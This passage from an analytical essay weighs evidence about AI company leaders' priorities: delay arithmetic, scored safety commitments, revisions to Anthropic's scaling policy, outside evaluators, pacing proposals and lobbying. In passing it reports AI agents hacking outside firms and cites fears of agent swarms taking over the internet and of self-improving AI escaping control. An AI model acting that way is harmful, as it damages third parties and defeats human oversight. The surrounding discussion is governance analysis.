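| Six months ahead | 110 + 110 + 110 + 110 = 440 | 100 + 100 + 100 + 100 = 400 | 40 |
| One month ahead | 110 + 100 + 100 + 100 = 410 | 100 + 70 + 70 + 70 = 310 | 100 |

The second company loses two and a half times as much as the first from the same delay. The first still launches its model two months ahead of everyone else. A scorer who counts months of delay would give the two leaders equal credit, although the second has shown a much greater willingness to lose.

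By this reasoning, Anthropic risked relatively little by waiting to release Mythos if it had a lead of several months, as Amodei says. The larger the lead he claims, the less the delay can show about his willingness to fall behind. OpenAI was in a weaker position when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, if Constellation Research was right that its releases had fallen behind, so a delay of the same length would have risked more. That greater risk partly makes up for the fact that customers would not have wanted the model as it was.

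Outsiders could test a prediction that follows from Amodei's strategy. If he wants Anthropic to lead so that it can be careful, the company should give up some of its lead for caution whenever it has one, and should sometimes let a competitor pass. It gave up part of a lead in the spring of 2026. Waiting four months while a competitor with an equally good model took its customers would be a harder test, and Anthropic has not yet publicly faced such a test with a model as valuable as Mythos.

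## Public promises and disclosures, and whether they were kept

A company can also tell the public in advance what it would do if caution meant losing ground to a rival. AI companies have done this since 2023, in pledges to governments and in *safety frameworks*, policies that list the dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Such a promise is easy to make. It becomes evidence about a leader once keeping it requires a sacrifice and outsiders can see whether the company kept it.

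Few promises are specific enough for outsiders to catch a company breaking them. Such a promise has to name a particular act, set a date or a trigger, and leave something to check. OpenAI's 2023 compute pledge named an amount and a period, but outsiders had no usage figures to check. Other promises are so vague that a breach is hard to prove. In 2023 companies told the White House that they "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", and a company would almost have to abolish those teams before anyone could prove that it had broken its word.

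### Two attempts to score promises

Seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company lets outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. They then searched for evidence in material the 16 companies had themselves published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on about three quarters of the items, and the whole team settled the rest.

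The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, Anthropic scored 80%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. Companies did worst at protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied the weights could run the model. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on this commitment. Wang and colleagues give the average for it as 17% in their abstract but 22.9% in their results. Only the 17% figure fits their other findings, because the other five companies each met at most two of the three indicators, so the average can't exceed 10 out of 48, or 21%.

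A score on this rubric depends on what a company published, which may differ from what it did. A company with excellent but secret security gets zero, although even a careful company has good reason to keep some of its security secret. Most companies got full marks for watermarking audio and images, many because they don't make models that produce either. The scorers gave credit for good steps even if a company's other conduct contradicted them. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

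The individual items are more useful than the totals for judging motives. All 16 companies described what their models can do, which they would have done anyway to sell them. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams enough resources or authority. This could mean that companies keep the promises that suit them and neglect those that get in the way of a launch. But no company got the point for helping citizens understand AI, which would have cost little and helped its image, so some of the gaps may be due to inattention. Wang and colleagues also couldn't tell whether companies did any of these things because of their promises. They recommend that companies report what they changed after signing.

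Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed what 12 companies had promised in their frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied the best of the 12 companies' practices on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Even if nobody yet knows how to manage AI as airlines manage aircraft, that difficulty alone can't explain the gap, because at least one competitor had already put each of those practices in writing. The gap was widest for governance, where the median was 20% and a company that copied the best practices would score 75%. Seven companies, for example, scored zero on involving internal auditors.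 Companies can borrow such arrangements from other industries without any scientific breakthrough, but auditors and independent risk officers also limit what a chief executive can do.

Most of the frameworks used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development, and left unclear who would make the final decision. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. A leader who wanted credit for caution without giving up any freedom would write promises like these, but so would a sincere leader who didn't know what future models would be like.

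### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The best-known promise in any of these frameworks was much firmer. In its original *Responsible Scaling Policy* of September 2023, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause scaling, or delay releases, "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with its safety procedures. Scaling meant making its models broadly more capable. The policy grouped these procedures into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help.

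Anthropic also wrote in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not make its own acceptable, because such reasoning could start a race to the bottom. Its statement *Responsible Capability Scaling* welcomed the British government's support for policies of this kind. The statement called the pause commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of Anthropic's policy and stressed that the company was acting unilaterally.

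Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, trace how the exception for rivals grew from one version to the next.

| Version | What Anthropic promised about stopping | How rivals' conduct could change this |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | To pause scaling or delay release if safeguards fell behind | Anthropic might loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe |
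| 2.0, October 2024 | Not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer reached a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No general promise to pause | Anthropic will delay if it is clearly ahead, or if all its relevant competitors can show that their models are safe |

At the start of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate safeguards were in place. The company dropped that commitment nine months later.

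Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections unconditionally, but security strong enough to stop hostile states from stealing its models is now mainly a recommendation to the industry. The policy also adds requirements for a new Risk Report every three to six months and a new safety Roadmap, whose contents Anthropic calls public goals rather than hard commitments.

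The remaining promises to delay are narrow. They apply only to "highly capable" models. For AI research, that means a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic decides whether these conditions hold.

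### What the other companies changed

Ten months earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI announced that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and satisfy itself that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the last condition, so that condition is not a serious restriction.

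According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI put some training on hold because a model might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability. During the pause, it declared its original framework, mostly written in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own, though the framework was supposed to prepare for such models. OpenAI did have reason to think its old rules inadequate, since its agents had just broken into another firm. A cynic would say it discarded the rules just as they began to apply, although it paused the training anyway.

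Google DeepMind was already hedging in the February 2025 version of its framework. It presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted them too. Anthropic's 2026 policy is much closer to this approach than to Anthropic's original policy. Semafor noted that the chief executives of both companies had recently doubted whether any one company could slow down without help from regulators.

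Meta's change is harder to classify. Meta (2025) promised to "stop development" of any model that reached its critical risk threshold if it could not make the model safer. A model reached the threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the attacks Meta had described, so one that just matched a rival's dangerous model might not have counted. The document's successor, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, no longer mentions stopping in the corresponding sentence and instead refers readers to a table of measures. Elsewhere in the framework, Meta still sets a condition, writing that it would develop or deploy a dangerous model once it had put safeguards in place and validated them.

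Meta also made its policy stricter in some ways. A model now needs only to "substantially contribute" to an attack to count, and the policy covers loss of control over AI as well as weapons and hacking. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new version significantly more rigorous. That is a fair description of its scope, but Meta's opening statement about stopping has become less plain. A scorer who recorded only whether the framework got stronger or weaker would miss one of these changes.

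### Why Anthropic says it changed its mind

Anthropic's main reason is that pausing while others went ahead could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. It admitted that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

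Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in a post published with the policy. The company had hoped that its thresholds would produce agreement about when AI had become dangerous, but models approached them without clearly crossing them. In biology, for example, its models pass most of the quick tests, so Anthropic can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but the tests aren't enough to show that it is high. Laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic expected. Some of the security it had in mind for later models may be impossible for one company to provide. The research organisation RAND describes its highest security standard as "currently not possible".

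Williams and Freund also argue that the old policy gave everyone at the company a motive to conclude that a model hadn't crossed a high threshold, because admitting that it had could trigger a pause. Without that consequence, they argue, staff can describe the danger more honestly. The argument is good, but it applies to every promise with a serious penalty, so if Anthropic accepted it in general, it could never make a binding promise.

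The existence of less careful rivals can't explain the reversal, because Anthropic already had competitors in 2023 and had considered their dangerous models and refused to treat them as an excuse. Anthropic's lower expectations of governments and of safety testing could explain it, since a lone pause does more good if it is likely to persuade others to act.

### The critics' answer

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thanks Anthropic for announcing the change before it needed to, but insists that the company broke promises people had relied on. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a longtime critic of Anthropic, who says its employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Odysseus. Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic employee, had scolded a doubter online for missing how clear the conditions for a pause were. Hubinger replies that he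 was only describing what the conditions were and never claimed they wouldn't change.

Mowshowitz and Habryka complain about what Anthropic's promise to pause was worth, but neither thinks the company should pause just because it once said it would. Some critics go further and argue that a pledge was never informative if the company drops it as it starts to limit what the company can do.

An example with invented numbers shows when a pledge to pause would distinguish sincere leaders from insincere ones. Suppose a leader who doesn't intend to pause would gain 15 in goodwill and recruits by making the pledge, and sees a 20% chance that the danger threshold will be reached. If the company would then lose 100 by openly breaking the pledge, the expected loss is 20. That is more than the gain, so only a sincere leader would make the pledge. But if the company can revise its own policy, and would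 lose only 20 from bad publicity by withdrawing the pledge shortly before the threshold is reached, the expected loss falls to 4 and the insincere leader makes the pledge too.

Anthropic had always kept the right to revise its policy, and withdrawing the pledge seems to have done the company little harm beyond unfriendly headlines and anger from people who follow AI safety closely. So the critics are largely right that the pledge revealed little about what Anthropic's leaders would do at a high threshold.

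Anthropic has kept at least part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In May 2025 it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, including filters that block questions about chemical and biological weapons, although it wasn't sure that its models had crossed the threshold that required them. It says it built the safeguards because of the policy. Keeping the promise came at some expense, but Anthropic says the expense was reasonable, so this was a fairly easy test. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months of the original, so the promise may have influenced rivals whether or not Anthropic's leaders would have honoured all of it.

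### A change of mind, or a promise never meant?

A public-spirited leader would drop a pledge they had stopped believing in, and a leader who had only wanted credit for the pledge would drop it too, though perhaps in a different way.

A sincere leader has no reason to wait until a pledge becomes burdensome before dropping it. Anthropic dropped its pledge before declaring that any model had crossed a threshold that would require a pause, which counts in its favour, but it may have been close to that point. On 10 February, it recorded in the public log of changes to its policy that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached a lower threshold, for automating the work of a junior researcher (Anthropic, 2026). Crossing that threshold would have required a formal case that the risks were under control. By Amodei's account, the company also had its first Mythos-class models in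 February, and it replaced the policy two weeks after the log entry.

Some earlier revisions made the policy stricter. In October 2024 Anthropic added a threshold for models that speed up AI research, and in March 2025 it added another for models that help with weapons programmes. Other revisions relaxed a requirement shortly before it would have applied. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its tests for ASL-4 before training a model at ASL-3, but it withdrew the promise in March 2025, two months before activating ASL-3 safeguards. In May, the month of the activation, it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to withstand sophisticated insiders. Its reason was plausible, since it expected the danger to come from large numbers of users rather than from theft by a few employees. Each change is easy to defend on its own, but the timing counts somewhat against Anthropic, because a leader who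 had simply learned from experience would sometimes tighten a requirement just before it applied.

The best evidence of a leader's priorities may be what the company offers in place of a broken promise. A leader who believes that pausing alone is futile can still accept limits that don't let a rival get ahead. Anthropic's commitment to delay when it has a clear lead is one, though it applies in very few situations. Williams and Freund suggest others that the company left out, such as minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability. These would be relatively cheap and would not let a rival get ahead, so the argument about careless rivals doesn't explain why they are missing. Williams and Freund also think that Anthropic has done less to get binding regulation than its own argument requires.

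A sincere leader would also correct people who read too much into the pledge while the pledge was still attracting recruits and goodwill. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic gave the impression that the pledge was binding and failed to correct it. This reflects less badly on Anthropic if senior staff also believed the pledge was binding, as some seem to have.

A company's later conduct can also be evidence. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. That summer it stopped training unreleased models for several weeks, though no general pledge required it to. Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. This pause probably doesn't settle the matter, because it lasted only a few weeks and Anthropic spent it dealing with agents that had hacked outsiders, which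 was in its own interest.

The record fits a real change of mind slightly better than a deception, because a deceiver could have kept the old wording, used the exception for rivals later, and avoided months of criticism. The record doesn't fit a leader who was ever willing to pause regardless of the consequences.

Dropping difficult promises also improves a company's record of keeping the rest. By April 2026 Anthropic had achieved two goals on its new Roadmap by launching some ambitious research projects on security and completing an internal report on its data policies. Launching a project is much easier than succeeding at it, and Anthropic has since replaced the research goal with more detailed ones. If one company keeps six of ten hard promises and another keeps all three of its easy ones, the second scores far higher on the percentage of promises kept.

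### When openness looks like failure

Reports about models and incidents can be evidence of a company's priorities, because rivals, journalists and lawyers can use whatever the company admits against it. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and published four lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, changed some test tasks without updating the policy, and left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. In one area, its tests weren't designed to establish the safety margin it had promised. Counting published lapses would favor companies that never publish such reviews.

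How much credit a company deserves for a disclosure depends on what it had to lose. Anthropic judged that all four lapses it admitted posed minimal risk, and admitting small faults is a well-known way to seem honest. OpenAI took a bigger risk in August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in a model it wanted to sell. Anthropic also played down its own models' hacking incidents in a letter to Congress, which is serious enough to outweigh several admissions about late tests.

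Scorers can easily penalize the wrong company. Suppose Company A discloses nine safety incidents in a year and Company B discloses two. A tracker that counts incidents would rank B as far safer. A rubric like Wang and colleagues' has the opposite bias, because it gives a zero when a company discloses nothing. Neither method distinguishes a company that has few incidents from one that hides them.

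The share of independently discovered incidents that a company had already disclosed is a better measure of its openness than the number of its disclosures. Suppose outsiders independently find four incidents at A, three of which A had already disclosed. A then seems to disclose about three quarters of its incidents, so its nine disclosures suggest a total of about 12. At B, outsiders find six, only one of which B had disclosed. B seems to disclose about a sixth, so its two disclosures also suggest a total of about 12. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. With so few incidents, the estimates are very rough, and outsiders are more likely to find incidents that are hard to hide.

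### When the law requires disclosure

No law required Anthropic to publish its policy in 2023. California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use only internally, according to Stelling and colleagues. In the European Union, developers of the riskiest general-purpose models can show they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires them to submit a framework to the EU's AI Office. Anthropic lists New York's RAISE Act among the laws starting to require published frameworks.

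Self-interested leaders are now about as likely to publish a framework as public-spirited ones, so publishing one is no longer evidence of a leader's motives. But the contents may become more reliable, because a company can now get into legal trouble over them.

Outsiders can still learn something from what a company discloses beyond the legal minimum. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, and said that its older framework includes practices that go further. Anthropic also keeps a separate compliance document. Williams and Freund think that much of what Anthropic puts in its public Risk Reports resembles what companies must already report to regulators. If so, Anthropic goes beyond the minimum on that material by making it public.

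California's law may also discourage clear promises. A company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A promise to test every model within 30 days is much easier to break than a promise to test "as appropriate", so the law gives even honest companies a reason to write vaguely. But $1 million is less than a thousandth of one percent of the $131 billion in cash that Anthropic reported this autumn, so the fine is a weak incentive both to write vaguely and to keep an expensive promise.

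### Letting outsiders in

Once every large company has to publish reports about itself, a company can go further by letting outsiders check them. Anthropic's 2026 policy requires an external review only when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the published version leaves out so much that a reader couldn't judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model is that capable, and its executives, board or Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body that helps oversee the company) decide whether the omissions are that serious. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request a review and approve the reviewer.

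The terms for reviewers are fairly demanding. The reviewing organisation can have no financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers can have no close personal ties to anyone there. They see the report with almost nothing removed, and they may publish their disagreements if they leave out confidential details. But Anthropic writes the report, so the reviewers may never learn about something it omits, such as a manager ignoring a warning.

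An *embedded evaluator*, an outside assessor who works inside the company with access like an employee's, could hear of it. A company's willingness to have one is also a good way to tell leaders apart. Any company that agrees risks leaked secrets and gives up some staff time, but one that intends to cut corners instead of following its own rules also risks exposure, so it should be less willing to agree.

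Outside evaluation works only if the evaluator can speak freely. When Anthropic redacted METR's October assessment, METR could at least tell readers, because it had secured the right to do so. Otherwise, a company could advertise that it had given an evaluator access, then quietly end that access when the findings became unwelcome. Outsiders should ask who chose the evaluator, who can withdraw access, and whether the evaluator may tell the public if the company withdraws it.

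## Willingness to cooperate with rivals and accept regulation

A company can give outside evaluators access on its own, but most of what AI leaders proposed in 2026 also requires rivals or governments to act. Such an offer is a *conditional commitment*, a promise that takes effect only if others act first or at the same time. If the others never act, the leader gets credit for the offer without having to carry it out.

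### Six months of offers

On 4 June Anthropic published a post called "When AI Builds Itself", which warned that AI systems might soon design and build their own successors (recursive self-improvement) and that people could lose control of them. Scientific American (2026) quotes its main proposal, that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Anthropic did not offer to slow its own development, but it offered research by its in-house institute into what a credible slowdown would require, including ways for rivals to check that everyone had stopped. It also promised to "take actions" to help build such a system, though The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* noted that it didn't say which.

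OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law dated two days earlier, is more about who should decide the pace of AI than about what the pace should be. OpenAI wanted democratic governments to decide, with advice from a stronger CAISI, the federal centre that evaluates AI models. A leader would write this either if they thought companies had no right to make such choices or if they expected Congress to take years to act.

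In the next appeal, "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July, AI company staff asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, noted that the appeal does not call on any company to slow down now. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, counted 1,134 signatories as of 28 July, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed, as did Google's head of AI safety.

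Amodei was the only chief executive of a frontier company among the prominent names at the top of the letter's list of signatories. The absence of Altman, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind from those names is poor evidence against them, because the letter came from employees and nearly a quarter of the signatories were anonymous. Altman also told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the "need" to slow development with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

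On 12 September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that he had changed his mind because AI was now speeding up its own development and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Under his three-step plan, companies would first admit embedded evaluators, then companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step.

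Altman replied within a day that OpenAI would match the evaluators, and Musk posted "Dario is right" (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella also agreed within hours (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that everyone else uses to compete, disagreed.

Huang signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, along with Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that hears from all of these. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though President Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei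 told reporters that it was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Outsiders can learn almost nothing from these signatures about whether a leader puts the common good ahead of winning, because supporters and opponents of a slowdown all signed, and refusing in front of the president would have been awkward for any of them.

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, which set out five principles for legislation and listed things Anthropic was already doing. Hours later Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and that nobody pass a limit without first proving that their safeguards are adequate. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, found that their post did not set a first limit, say who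 would check compliance or include a penalty.

| Statement | What the speaker took on at once | What depends on others |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's post, June | Research on how to verify a slowdown | Any slowdown |
| OpenAI's blueprint, June | No limit on its own pace | Federal law |
| Staff letter, July | Nothing | American and international action |
| Amodei's first essay, September | Embedded evaluators | Common standards, limits on pace, agreement with China |
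| Altman's reply, September | A promise to match the evaluators | Everything else in Amodei's plan |
| White House Accord, September | Voluntary controls, audits and board oversight | Any legal force |
| Amodei's second essay, November | A 14-day wait before using new frontier models for capabilities research, a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, staff moves, a pause in new frontier releases | A wait of 60 to 90 days, power to block models, capability thresholds |
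| Altman and Brockman's post, November | No new limit of its own | Shared limits on capability |

Even the middle column is softer than it looks, since Amodei calls Anthropic's November steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

### Why "I will if you will" is hard to read

Game theory has two simple models of this situation, and a conditional offer means something different in each. Suppose companies A and B each choose whether to race or to pace themselves. The first number in each cell is what A gets and the second is what B gets. In a *prisoner's dilemma* the payoffs might be:

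| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gets 1 more by racing than by pacing, whatever B does. The same is true of B, so two selfish companies both race and get 1 each, although they would each have gotten 3 by pacing together.

An *assurance game* needs only one change, which is to swap the 3s and the 4s:

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
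| **A paces** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Beating a slower rival is now worth less than slowing down together, perhaps because the winner of a race might not survive it. A selfish company will slow down if it expects the other to. If company A thinks company B will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 4*p* to A and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so A slows down when *p* is above one half. Two selfish companies that distrust each other will still race.

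A leader who believes that an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, including shareholders, may prefer to cooperate as long as rivals do, even without caring about anyone else. For that leader, the problem in the staff letter would be an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios called it.

Suppose a leader announces, "We will slow down if our rivals do." In the assurance game, a selfish leader means it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish leader doesn't mean it but has good reason to say it, because a rival who believes the offer and slows down raises the leader's payoff from 1 to 4. If a law would hold both companies to the bargain, the selfish leader means it even in the prisoner's dilemma, because both companies slowing down gives the leader 3 instead of 1. This is why self-interested firms may ask for common rules. A public-spirited leader could make the same announcement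 in all these cases.

A leader's concern for the public matters most to how they would respond to each level of cooperation by others. Suppose the public loses 8 if one company races and 10 if both do. In the prisoner's dilemma, company A always loses 1 by slowing down. If B slows down, A spares the public 8 by doing the same, so a leader with orientation *w* slows down when 8*w* ≥ 1, or *w* ≥ 0.125. If B races, A spares the public only 2 by slowing down, so the leader does so only when *w* ≥ 0.5. Leaders below 0.125 always race, those above 0.5 slow down even if the rival races, and those in between slow down only if the rival does. An honest offer to slow down if the rival does would place a leader in the middle group. In the assurance game, the offer no longer sets a lower bound on *w*, because a leader with *w* = 0 makes it too.

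An offer is also weaker evidence when its condition is hard to meet. As with pause pledges, a selfish leader risks little by making an offer that the company will probably never have to honour. Amodei's third step needs the cooperation of authoritarian governments, which he seeks "to the extent this is possible", so his support for it is weak evidence. His second step could happen sooner, so supporting it is riskier for a leader who doesn't mean it.

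### Asking for the whole schedule

Experimental economists use the strategy method to find out how much people would cooperate at each level of cooperation by others. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?*, used it with 44 students in Zurich. They put the students in groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. A student could keep a token or put it into a common project that returned 0.4 tokens to every member of the group. Contributing a token therefore left the student 0.6 tokens worse off and the group as a whole 0.6 better off. If all four contributed everything, each ended with 32 tokens, but a student who kept all 20 while the other three contributed everything ended with 44.

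Each student chose a contribution and also filled in a table stating how much they would give if the others gave an average of 0 tokens, 1 token, and so on up to 20. The researchers then picked one member of each group at random and used that student's table to set their contribution, based on the average the other three had chosen. Anyone's table might count for real money, so filling it in just to look generous was risky.

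Half of the students gave more when others gave more, though most of them gave somewhat less than the others' average. 30% gave nothing, however much others gave. 14% gave more as others' contributions rose to about half of their tokens, then gave less as contributions rose further. The rest fitted no clear pattern.

The table distinguishes students who would match others' contributions from students who would never give anything. Ordinary behaviour can hide this difference, because both contribute zero in a group where nobody else contributes. Similarly, an AI leader in a race who would gladly slow down if others did looks exactly like one who never would, as long as nobody else slows down.

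A leader could publish a similar table. Amodei's waiting period is a convenient unit, because it is a number of days during which a company doesn't use its newest model to help build a better one. Three hypothetical leaders might fill it in like this:

| What rivals do | Waits regardless | Waits more if others wait | Never waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival waits | 60 days | 14 days | 0 days |
| One close rival waits 60 days | 60 days | 35 days | 0 days |
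| All American rivals wait 60 days | 60 days | 60 days | 0 days |

Anthropic has in effect published waiting periods for two cases. It will wait 14 days if no other company does, and Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier company wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days at first. Anthropic has not said what it would do if only OpenAI matched its wait, which is the most useful case still missing. OpenAI's November post contains no such numbers.

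In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day wait absurdly inadequate. He calculates that if six more generations of models lead to the point of no return, waiting 14 days for each would give humanity only 84 more days. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do.

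A small unilateral wait can matter more than Häggström's arithmetic implies, but only if rivals respond to it. If two companies each promise to wait three quarters as long as the other, both promises hold only when neither waits at all. If each adds 14 days that don't depend on the other, the wait *x* must satisfy *x* = 14 + 0.75*x*, so both wait 56 days.

The students filled in their tables honestly largely because the researchers enforced what they wrote. A leader who didn't intend to slow down could publish an attractive schedule in the hope that rivals would slow first. Like any other promise, the schedule would be weak evidence without outside checks and a penalty for breaking it.

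### Positions on bills, and political money

The specific rules AI company leaders ask for are more revealing than whether they say they want regulation. OpenAI's June blueprint and Amodei's November essay both propose federal law, but the two proposals would leave companies with very different amounts of freedom.

| Question | OpenAI, June | Amodei, November |
|---|---|---|
| Can an outside body stop a release? | No. CAISI would evaluate the model and recommend changes, and the company could release it if CAISI missed its deadline | Yes, and it could stop internal training too |
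| What happens to state laws on the same risks? | Federal law would replace them | States could go further in most areas |
| Does following the rules protect a company from being sued? | There should be no blanket protection | No |
| Who checks the company? | An independent auditor every year, plus periodic technical assessments | Government or licensed testers, plus embedded evaluators |

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei had already asked in June for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. His positions on state law and liability also give Anthropic less protection than it could plausibly have asked for. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees with both positions, although he thinks Anthropic's general standard of safety is still woefully inadequate.

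OpenAI's version would keep launches under the company's control, as a leader intent on winning would want. There is also a reasonable public-interest argument for it, because CAISI would be a young institution short of experts, and its veto might delay useful models without making them safer. OpenAI's November proposal seems stricter than its June one because a company would have to demonstrate its safeguards before passing each threshold. Outsiders can't tell how much stricter it is until OpenAI says who could refuse permission.

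In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that such rules should be federal. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill although it would have covered his company. The governor vetoed it. Anthropic endorsed a milder successor, SB 53, which became law in 2025 without OpenAI's endorsement.

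OpenAI now recommends SB 53 as a foundation for federal law, and its *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* encourages other states to pass matching laws until they add up to a national standard. OpenAI may have changed its view, or it may prefer an existing mild law to a stronger one that might replace it. Bores complains that OpenAI lobbies against third-party audits in the states, which is harder to reconcile with its June blueprint, where it asks for annual third-party audits nationwide. OpenAI could consistently do both if it wanted one set of auditors instead of several, but then it would presumably lobby for the federal audits at least as hard as it lobbies against the state ones.

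Political donations complicate the comparison. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state regulation of AI, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Its backers include Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and it campaigned against Bores. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to a fund that supports President Trump. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Meta has put tens of millions of dollars into its own political funds.

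Brockman's donations are personal, so they are better evidence about him than about Altman. But he signed the accord for OpenAI and wrote the November post with Altman, so anyone who counts those statements in OpenAI's favour should also consider the donations. He may sincerely think that conflicting state laws would do more harm than good. Anthropic's donation supports its stated views and also helps elect people who would write rules it can already meet. None of these sums is large for the donors, so which side the money supports is more informative than the amount.

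OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) accepts that companies building AI have a responsibility to be clear about how they advocate. A full disclosure would list every bill a company lobbied on, the changes it asked legislators to make, what its trade associations said, and what its senior executives donated. Trade associations should be included because a company can praise a bill in public while letting its trade association oppose it.

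### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In 2018, OpenAI promised something much more demanding than any of these. If a careful rival came close to building AGI, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it instead. The details would vary by case, but OpenAI's charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

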